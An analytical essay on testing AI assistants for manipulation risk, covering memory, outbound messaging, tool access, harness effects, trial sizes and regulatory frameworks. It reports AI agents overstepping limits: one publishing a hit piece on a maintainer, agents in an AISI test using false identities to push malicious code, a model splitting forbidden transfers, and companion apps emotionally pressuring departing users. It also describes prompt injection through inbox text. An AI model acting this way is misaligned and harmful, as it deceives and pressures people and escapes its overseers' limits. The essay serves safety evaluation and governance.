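Evidence from real people suggests that personal details make a model slightly more persuasive on political issues, on average, with less certain gains on other topics. The evidence that stored memories let a model learn more about people and flatter them more comes mostly from simulated users and invented memories. The trials of repeated contact with real people have been about attachment and well-being. None of these experiments gave a model a persuasive goal and let it talk to the same people for weeks, with memory on for some and off for others.

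Such a trial could also test the model-level argument that a tester can add the contents of a memory by hand. Some participants would have a single conversation with a model that had no information about them, as in most existing studies. Others would have a single conversation with a model given a full and accurate file on them. The rest would talk to the model every day for several weeks, half with memory and half without. The model would have the same weights and persuasive instructions in every group.

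If one conversation with a model that had notes about a person influenced them as much as daily conversations with a model that had memory, testers could use a page of notes instead of running a trial for weeks. If daily contact had a large effect even without memory, a company would need a longer test even if it never added memory to its product. If the effect was large only when memory and daily contact were combined, testers would not find it with either a single conversation using notes or a long trial without memory.

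A developer whose single-session results are far below the danger level could run a fairly small trial, because it would only need to detect a large increase. For an 80% chance of detecting that memory raises a success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the trial would need about 450 people in each group, roughly as many as chatted with Gemini 3 Pro in Google DeepMind's study. If the results were already close to the danger level, even a doubling could be too much, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 people in each group. In either case, the researchers would have to keep people in the study for weeks and use a harmless stand-in for the harm, such as handing over the password to a dummy account.

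## Whether outbound messaging and agent access add new routes of influence

The people in the experiments on memory and repeated contact had agreed to take part, and the AI could not choose when to approach them. Outbound messaging and agent access remove both limits. They let a system write to Ruth before she opens the app, and to her daughter, who has never used it. Supporters of the model-level view can reply that the same model writes the message, so if it cannot persuade people in a chat, it will not persuade them by email either. The two sides disagree about whether a system can gain influence by reaching more people at better moments when the model's skill stays the same.

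### What a system gains by starting contact

A system that can start conversations can choose when to have them. Suppose Ruth rarely opens the assistant, and a conversation has a 0.01% chance of talking her into a ruinous investment on an ordinary day, but a 1% chance on the evening after she has lost money in the markets. If she has one such evening every ninety days, a conversation on a random day has about a 0.02% chance of persuading her. An assistant that messages her on the bad evening has a 1% chance, almost fifty times as high, even though its arguments are no better. That increase would exceed the twentyfold margin in the earlier example. Timing matters less for someone who talks to the assistant every day, because she would talk to it on the bad evening anyway.

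It can also choose whom to message. If it could identify the recently bereaved customers in the earlier example and write only to them, it would succeed 5% of the time instead of about 0.06%. Both examples assume it has the necessary information, so outbound messaging is more dangerous when combined with memory or access to someone's accounts.

The channel and the identity matter because they affect what the recipient believes about the sender. Ruth knows that the assistant in her app is an AI made by a particular company, but her daughter, reading an email from an unfamiliar address, knows only what is in the email.

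The success rate S does not account for how many people the system reaches. If it contacts N people, the expected number of people harmed is N × S. With S at 0.1%, one person is harmed among 1,000 customers and a hundred among 100,000 strangers, on average. If a product only replies to customers who contact it, N cannot exceed the number of customers. If a system can write to anyone, N depends on how many addresses it finds and how many messages it can send, and no test of the weights puts a limit on either. The company's objective only limited the share of customers harmed, so it would not count harm to Ruth's daughter.

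Outbound messaging and agent access matter more for some threats than for others. A swindler can already send the model's text from his own email account, so outbound messaging mainly saves him work. But a misaligned model without outbound messaging can reach only the people who talk to it.

### Messages to a product's own users

A product can message its users first in two ways. Ruth might ask for a summary of her spending every Friday, and so choose the time and the subject herself. Or the software might message her when a fund she owns falls, or when she has not opened the app for a week. Both use much the same technology, but in the second case the company or the model chooses when to write, and the company may gain from bringing her back.

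This commercial interest is clearest in AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. They studied how the apps respond when a user says goodbye.

"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The apps may differ in both their models and their instructions, so the comparison cannot show which produced the tactics.

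In a controlled experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, said goodbye and received one of six fixed replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
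| Refusal to let the user go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary farewell, but the largest gain was under a minute and a half. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, and enjoyment explained none of these effects. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only long enough to be polite. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that relies on them may lose customers.

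The researchers used one short sentence for each tactic, and a weak model could have written any of them. A developer who tested only how well its model argues would therefore learn little about this kind of influence. But keeping someone in a chat for another minute is a much smaller effect than changing what she does with her savings.

The experiment also did not test outbound messaging. The app's reply prolonged a visit that the user had started, whereas a message on Ruth's phone could start a new one after she had left. The earlier calculation of risk over ninety contacts based that number on Ruth's habits, and an assistant that writes first could increase it. She may find a notification easier to ignore than a reply in an open chat, but De Freitas and colleagues did not compare the two.

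### Contact with people who never chose the product

The best-known field test of AI accounts on strangers took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. They randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of comment.

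According to the researchers' draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 17% of the comments written from the post alone earned a delta. The rate was 18% when the model also had the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from past posts, and 9% for a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. About 3% of human comments earned one. The similar rates with and without personal details fit the small average effect of such details in other experiments, though a sample of 478 posts could not have detected a small difference.

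The comparison with humans is less reliable. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because the posters later deleted them. If people the comment didn't persuade were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's true rate was lower. The human comments came from ordinary members, who may have put little effort into them. A delta also records only that someone reconsidered a view, in a forum that rewards doing so.

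The AI-run accounts claimed experiences that no AI could have had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments written in the voices of a survivor of sexual abuse, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. The researchers' draft paper reports that no forum user voiced suspicion that an AI had written the comments. The researchers did not compare these personas with accounts that admitted to being AI, so the experiment cannot show how much the false identities added to the comments' influence.

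The experiment also seriously breached research ethics. The researchers did not ask forum members for consent or consult the moderators, and they broke a forum rule against AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, though the university at first judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. The university later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal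 Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The people in that forum had asked for counter-arguments, but in February 2026 an AI agent put pressure on someone who had not. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change the agent had proposed. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for the decision. Shambaugh had no relationship with the agent, so he could not get rid of it by closing an account. The post was also public, so it could affect his reputation even if he never read it.

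The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had its own accounts and website, and set its own reminders to look for work and answer comments. The operator denied ordering or reviewing the attack, and said that when the agent reported a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking. The instruction file that defined the agent's personality told it to have strong opinions and not to back down, but did not tell it to harm anyone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human wrote the post. The operator's story is unverified, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people have exaggerated what such agents do and sometimes posed as them.

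Two details of the operator's account matter for inability claims. The agent could rewrite its own instruction file, so its configuration might have changed without anyone deciding to change it. The set of reachable configurations, R(c) in the earlier notation, would then include every personality the agent could write for itself. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did, and a developer could hardly have monitored the deployment.

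The attack failed in its apparent aim of getting the maintainers to accept the code. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post before his. This is only his impression, and he was involved in the dispute, but it suggests that an agent can influence onlookers even when it fails to persuade its target. A developer that followed Akbulut and colleagues in separating coercion from manipulation might class public shaming as coercion and leave it out of its claim.

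The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more deliberate attempt in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

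The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, a combination that the public does not get. It is unclear whether the agent understood that the people it contacted were real. The ten runs were not independent, since one agent left behind accounts and material that others found and used. The runs cannot support an estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

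The AISI case comes closest to the threat that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, in which a model uses people to get around a technical barrier. The agent needed a person to approve its code, and open internet access let it look for one. In a chat window, the same model could have written the messages but not created the accounts or sent the messages.

### Tool access and refusals

Agent access may also change which actions a model will take. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B with and without tools. The models acted for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. In the first setting, a model could only reply in text. In the second, it could make transfers, but the software blocked forbidden ones. In the third,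 the software recorded forbidden transfers and let them through. The 1,500 tests used the same prompts and rules in all three settings.

The table gives the share of tests in which a model with tools attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer presented as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Request that needed arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
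| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so in up to 18% of tests, depending on the type of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. Neither model could make a forbidden transfer without tools, so part of the increase in violations with tools comes from the study's design. The more informative result is that, with tools, Llama often did what it had refused to do in chat. In one example, it declined a $2,000 transfer in chat, but split it into two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool and the software let them through.

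This experiment measured rule-breaking, not manipulation, so it cannot show whether tools made the models better at influencing people. It covered one task and two fairly old models, and the requests were designed to test the limits of the rules, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer violations. It matters for safety cases that rely on refusals. If Ruth's assistant refuses in chat to write to her daughter under a false name, the company cannot assume that it would refuse once it could send the email. The company would have to repeat the test with the email tool connected, and count attempts as well as messages sent.

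*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software, distinguishes the point where a failure appears from the point where someone made it possible. By the operator's account, the attack on Shambaugh appeared when the agent published its post, but the operator had made it possible by letting the agent publish without review. A test of the model alone would not have examined that permission or the lack of review.

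### Resistance, filters and scale

The evidence so far also supports the view that unsolicited contact is a weak route of influence. Both maintainers held firm, and most people who replied to a manipulative companion insisted on leaving. Platforms also look for automated accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owners. On this view, an assistant Ruth has trusted for months is more dangerous than any number of messages from strangers.

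These defences have gaps. Reddit's filters missed 13 accounts, and the researchers gathered hundreds of observations before the experiment ended. Software maintainers routinely review strangers' work and expect some of it to be bad, whereas Ruth's daughter has no such routine for an email about her mother's finances. AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

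Even a high rate of resistance can leave many victims. Suppose filters stop 99% of a million messages, and 0.1% of the people who receive the rest are harmed. That is ten people, or one for every 100,000 messages sent. This rate would meet almost any per-message threshold, but the total might still exceed a limit on the number of people harmed.

Case reports cannot establish how often agents succeed in manipulating people. Even if an agent fails with all five people it targets, its true success rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Public cases are also a skewed sample. A target who never notices the deception will not report it, and people rarely write about agents that run for months without incident. The cases show that agents can reach strangers and pressure them, but the numbers of attempts and successes are unknown.

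A better study would avoid Zurich's mistakes. Researchers could ask volunteers to agree in advance to receive deceptive messages at unannounced times over several months, much as companies send staged phishing emails to their staff. Some messages would come from an AI and some from skilled humans, and each would ask for something harmless, such as a click on a dummy link. The volunteers would be more suspicious than the public, but they would be equally suspicious of both kinds of sender, so the comparison would still be informative.

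Without such a study, a developer has little basis for choosing a margin that would cover outbound messaging. It could leave the feature out of the covered configurations, or rely on controls that work however skilled the model is. The company could allow the assistant to write only to people Ruth has named, label every message as coming from an AI, and require her approval before sending. These controls would limit N and prevent false identities. The approval step works only if Ruth reads the messages, and after three months of good advice she may have stopped.

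## Whether testing the strongest configuration covers later features

If the company expects to eventually give Ruth's assistant memory, email and outbound messaging, it could switch them all on before the first release and run one demanding test. If the assistant can't manipulate people even with all of these features, it seems reasonable to conclude that it couldn't with fewer. The model-level view depends on this argument to let one test of the weights cover every product the company later builds on them.

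The argument has three steps:

1. Build the most capable configuration, c*, and show that S(w, c*, p, t) is below the threshold τ.
2. Assume that adding a feature never reduces influence, so no configuration with fewer features has a higher success rate than c*.
3. Conclude that S is below τ for every configuration whose features c* already includes.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to show either that an added feature can reduce influence or that a later product has something c* lacked. An added feature might reduce influence because a real model may use it badly, and Ruth may react to it however well the model uses it. The assumption that added features never reduce influence is more plausible for a perfectly skilled manipulator, which could ignore any feature that didn't help.

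### Features that reinforce or interfere with each other

The table gives invented success rates for two features, with the threshold at 0.1%.

| Configuration | If the features reinforce each other | If the features interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Memory only | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| Outbound messaging only | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Both features | 0.20% | 0.06% |

If the features reinforce each other, a company that tests them separately will miss the danger, but a test with everything switched on will find it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that such cases exist: two AI agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone can reach it together. Its example is deliberately minimal, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites a practical case from work by OpenAI and Anthropic.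 An agent that reads outside text may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in it, and this does more damage if the agent also has powerful tools. Ruth's assistant might read a swindler's instructions in her inbox, but it could act on them only if it also had permission to send messages. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the risks of agents more to combinations of tools, data and context than to single tool calls.

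If the features interfere, the strongest-configuration argument fails. Unrequested messages about her money might put Ruth on her guard and make her trust the assistant less when they next talk. The assistant with both features would then pass the test at 0.06%, although with memory alone it would be at twice the threshold. A company that launched memory first would be relying on a claim that did not hold for memory alone. The same would be true if it launched both features and dropped the messages after complaints, since switching a feature off also changes the configuration.

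Interference also occurs in practice. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told only to be as persuasive as possible were more persuasive than models also told to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Both techniques were established in research on political persuasion, so a tester might well have included them in the "strongest" prompt.

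Work on software agents also shows that a tester can't find the strongest configuration just by counting features. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared four models on programming tasks in a simple harness, meaning the scaffolding around a model, and in three others. None of the other harnesses raised any model's score, and in five of the twelve comparisons the score was clearly lower. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that the complexity of the scaffolding does not predict how well it works.

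### The number of people a full test needs

The company would have to test every configuration unless it assumed that features never reduce influence. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example standard of 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%. Meeting it takes 4,603 people per configuration if none of them is harmed, because 4,603 is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ, the chance that n people in a row escape harm at a rate of 0.1%, is below 1%. Testing all sixteen configurations would take 73,648 people, and a fifth on-off feature would double that number.

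The company doesn't need more people in each test to correct for running sixteen tests. If any configuration were over the threshold, its own test would produce at least one success 99% of the time, which would be enough to defeat the claim. The bigger problem is that safe systems would fail too. If every configuration had a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, each test would still have a 37% chance of at least one success, and the sixteen tests together would be almost certain to produce one. To avoid rejecting such a system, the company would have to allow some successes, which means recruiting more people.

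The study by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, enough for two configurations. The sixteen tests would need 73,648 people for one model in one country. That is nearly as many as the 76,977 in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which took five months and which they believe to be the largest on AI persuasion. Running the sixteen tests would be expensive, but possible if each person has only one conversation. For one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited about 10,000 people in the United Kingdom in thirteen days. At that pace, recruiting 73,648 would take a little over three months.

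A test that matched Ruth's situation, with ninety conversations per person, would take 6.6 million conversations to cover all sixteen configurations and more than 400,000 to cover even one. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included about 91,000.

Software engineers reduce the number of tests with combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. For four on-off features, five configurations cover every combination of settings for every pair: the bare chat and the four configurations that each leave out one feature. Testing these five would take 23,015 people. It would catch the interference in the table, because one of the five has memory without messaging. But it could miss a problem that depends on three settings, for example if memory were dangerous only when messaging and email were both off.

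The company could also test only c* and rely on a safety margin to cover the other configurations. This may not take fewer people, because the number needed grows in proportion to the margin. If a rate of 0.1% is already dangerous, a twentyfold margin requires evidence that the rate is below 0.005%, which takes about 92,100 people. A sixteenfold margin takes about as many people as testing all sixteen configurations. The same holds at other danger levels. If 2% is dangerous, testing all sixteen configurations takes 3,648 people (228 each), fewer than the 4,603 needed to show a twentyfold margin on c* alone. Unlike testing every current configuration, though, a margin may also cover features that nobody has built yet.

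### How much later features could add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much models improve after their main training through tools, better prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each technique, they estimated how many times more computing power an unimproved model would have needed in training to do equally well. The estimate was more than five times for most techniques and more than twenty times for some. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, dates and mathematics, although training GPT-3 took about twenty times as much computing power.

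Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, and researchers may choose benchmarks that make their own techniques look better. They also expected diminishing returns from combining several techniques on the same task. They advised testing dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a safety buffer. They thought the buffer could be smaller if the developer monitored how customers used the model and responded to new risks.

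A gain in computing power doesn't convert directly into a safety margin for manipulation, but Hackenburg and colleagues offer a rough estimate. Across the models they tested, ten times as much training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of opinion change, so an enhancement equivalent to a twentyfold increase in compute would add about two points. This figure is uncertain because they found no reliable trend among the models that commercial developers had finished training in their own ways.

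Their estimate for an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible is closer to a test of c*. They used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personal information and training. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who had initially disagreed, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2. If resistance to a bad investment follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, the overall gain of 6.5 points would raise a success rate of 0.1% to about 0.23%, and the gain of 11.3 points among people who had disagreed would raise it to about 0.42%. A fivefold margin would cover either increase. But these were single conversations about politics, so they provide little evidence about the effects of memory or outbound messaging.

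### One model with two scores

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and goals for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from the same day. The best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

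| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose this were a test of a dangerous ability and the company considered a score of 90% dangerous. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have reported a safety margin of 27 points, and changing the software would have eliminated it. More reasoning also doesn't always make a configuration stronger. With the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort.

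Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its explanation matters for safety tests because ChatGPT already used both settings, so the official test had measured a weaker system than the one customers had.

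These scores are only an analogy for manipulation. According to ARC Prize, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A record of what worked is therefore a reliable guide to the next move, whereas Ruth may reject an argument on Tuesday that she accepted on Monday, and she also remembers what the assistant tried. The settings also preserved the model's own reasoning within a game, while a product's memory mainly stores facts about a person between conversations. A chat of six exchanges contains little that a harness could discard. The analogy is better for a model that pursues a plan over three months of contact, because it would need to remember what it had tried.

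### How often the scaffolding matters

Researchers disagree about whether ARC-AGI-3 is typical. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the choice between models of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most such comparisons run each setup only once, although repeated runs of the same setup can differ by up to six points. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the 45 hardest programming tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of tasks, most differences between harnesses were within five points.

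The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the others with one model, partly because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. With another model, it did 14 points better than one of the other harnesses. A company that found the strongest configuration for one model would therefore have to search again when it changed the weights. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain in a fixed model's score.

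*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The scaffolding explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its programming task, the model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. For the company behind Ruth's assistant, this suggests that most routine updates won't invalidate a good test, as the model-level view holds. It is weaker evidence about memory or outbound messaging, which change what the assistant knows and whom it can reach, because the scaffolding in the study varied only in how it did the same task.

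The people at risk can also change while the average stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that scaffolding can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. Similarly, a new feature might make the assistant less persuasive to confident investors and more persuasive to bereaved customers without changing S for the whole population.

### Products that the developer does not control

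A company that plans its own features can build the strongest configuration, c*, before release. A single strong test of c*, with some checks of simpler configurations, then supports the model-level view for those features. If the company later adds a feature that c* did not include, the system-level view is stronger, because the old test gives no direct evidence about the new feature.

The problem is harder when outside firms build products on the model. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant rents its model from a large developer and adds its own memory and messaging. The developer tested neither, and the company may find a better harness than the developer used. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The figure is self-reported, but it shows how far an outside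 firm's result might differ from the one a developer relied on.

A claim about the developer's own chat product does not help Ruth, and few outside firms could afford to test thousands of people. The developer could publish the configurations it tested and require firms that go beyond them to provide their own evidence. Davidson and colleagues point out that developers can analyse requests and replies, restrict features and limit how often a customer uses the model, so the developer can enforce such a rule to some extent. But it sees only what passes through its interface. If the outside firm's software decides when to send the model's text to Ruth's daughter, the developer may never know. This case supports the system-level view on who needs new evidence, and the safeguards view for small firms that cannot produce it.

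Public weights favour the model-level view, because nobody can limit the configurations that strangers will build. The claim also has to cover changes to the weights themselves, so the company would need

S(w′, c, p, t) < τ

for every configuration c that anyone could realistically build and every set of weights w′ that someone could make by cheap further training. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so similar changes to such a model would cost less than $500,000, and in some cases less than $5,000.

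An outsider may be able to make a model more persuasive without changing its weights. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of the draft replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. Llama's effect on opinions rose from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. The second model was trained on 56,283 conversations with real people, so a lone scammer could not easily have produced it but could use it if someone else published it.

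Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back when someone invents a better harness. A test of the strongest configuration known in 2026 would have to support a claim about products built years later. That would require a larger margin than the evidence on persuasion can yet justify. If the developer cannot show that margin, it could keep the weights private and offer the model through an interface, where it can still withdraw access.

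## Which product changes reopen a safety assessment under current rules

Suppose that within a year a company gives its AI assistant memory, lets it message users first, and connects it to a tool that can email anyone, all without changing the model's weights. Few current rules would require the company to reassess the risk of manipulation. Developers' frameworks and American laws mostly reopen an assessment when the model changes. Some other laws reopen one when a feature changes, but lawmakers wrote them for social media, search engines and companion chatbots. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering all three changes.

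### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind defines its manipulation level by change over the course of interactions, but its rule for when to reassess is based on new versions of the model. The three features would therefore probably not trigger a new assessment.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework can't reopen a question about manipulation, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion there. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the requirements of California law and the EU code, does include harmful manipulation. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its safety report if its grounds for accepting the risks have weakened materially. One of its examples is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Adding memory, outbound messaging or an email tool changes how OpenAI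 uses or integrates a model, so it could require an update even if the weights stay the same.

In practice, it is hard to judge whether the risk has increased. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of three risks (cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three risks but not yet for manipulation. So if OpenAI added memory to a product, its staff would have no earlier estimate of manipulation risk to compare with. OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before it. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so selling Ruth a bad investment might not count.

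The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has no threshold for manipulating the public. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Adding a feature to an existing model meets neither condition.

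One of Anthropic's thresholds does depend on deployment. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to much higher odds of a global catastrophe. The loss of Ruth's savings would fall far short of that harm. Wider access could take a model over this threshold even if its weights stay the same. Manipulation matters here as a means of sabotage, and Anthropic says the case a developer makes might include evidence that its model lacks the propensity to manipulate users.

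Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the framework did not list manipulation among the risks, but its *Voluntary commitments* now does. Both companies thus address manipulation in the frameworks they wrote for regulators but set no threshold for it in their voluntary ones. That suggests legal requirements have done more than the companies' own priorities to keep the subject under review.

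### The European Union's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (10 July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these companies must always assess. The code defines it as the strategic use of persuasion, deception or tailored messages to distort what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" believe or do. It specifically mentions interactions over many turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Ruth is only one customer and not a high-stakes decision-maker, but an assistant with millions of customers like her could meet the definition.

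A developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds to a material extent. Two of the code's examples need no change to the weights:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through "access to additional tools".
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially.

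If a developer deliberately changes a model and releases the change, it must finish the new assessment before the release.

The email tool is the clearest case, because the code names additional tools as an example and its glossary treats a model with access to different tools as a different version. Outbound messaging is less clear, since a timer isn't obviously a tool, but the code also lists a model's degree of autonomy among the sources of risk. Memory changes how the product integrates the model, but a company could argue that this is a change to the product and not "to a model". The company might still owe an updated report, but only within a reasonable time, which could be after the launch.

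Much therefore depends on the word "materially". A company could cite the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personal information added less than half a point to a model's average effect on political opinions. A critic could reply that nobody has tested how memory affects persuasion over weeks of contact. The code somewhat supports the critic's position, because its signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

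The code also requires a company's initial tests to match the model's expected use, including the scaffolding and tools in any product the company is planning or considering. A company that already intends to add memory should therefore test the model with memory. Launching the feature later might then not reopen the assessment, because the earlier justification would cover it. This gives developers a reason to test a strong configuration early, although the rule doesn't cover features that nobody has thought of yet.

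A developer may skip outside evaluators and half-yearly updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher on benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any differences in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could materially raise the risk. That list omits affordances, such as access to tools, so the same weights with an email tool added might meet both conditions. They would fail only if the developer foresaw a materially different way for harm to occur, or had some other reason to think the risk had grown.

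OpenAI's version of the half-yearly update is even looser. Under the code, a developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI will skip it if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Adding an email tool would change the model's affordances, so the code's exemption would no longer apply, but the one in OpenAI's framework might.

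### The AI Act itself

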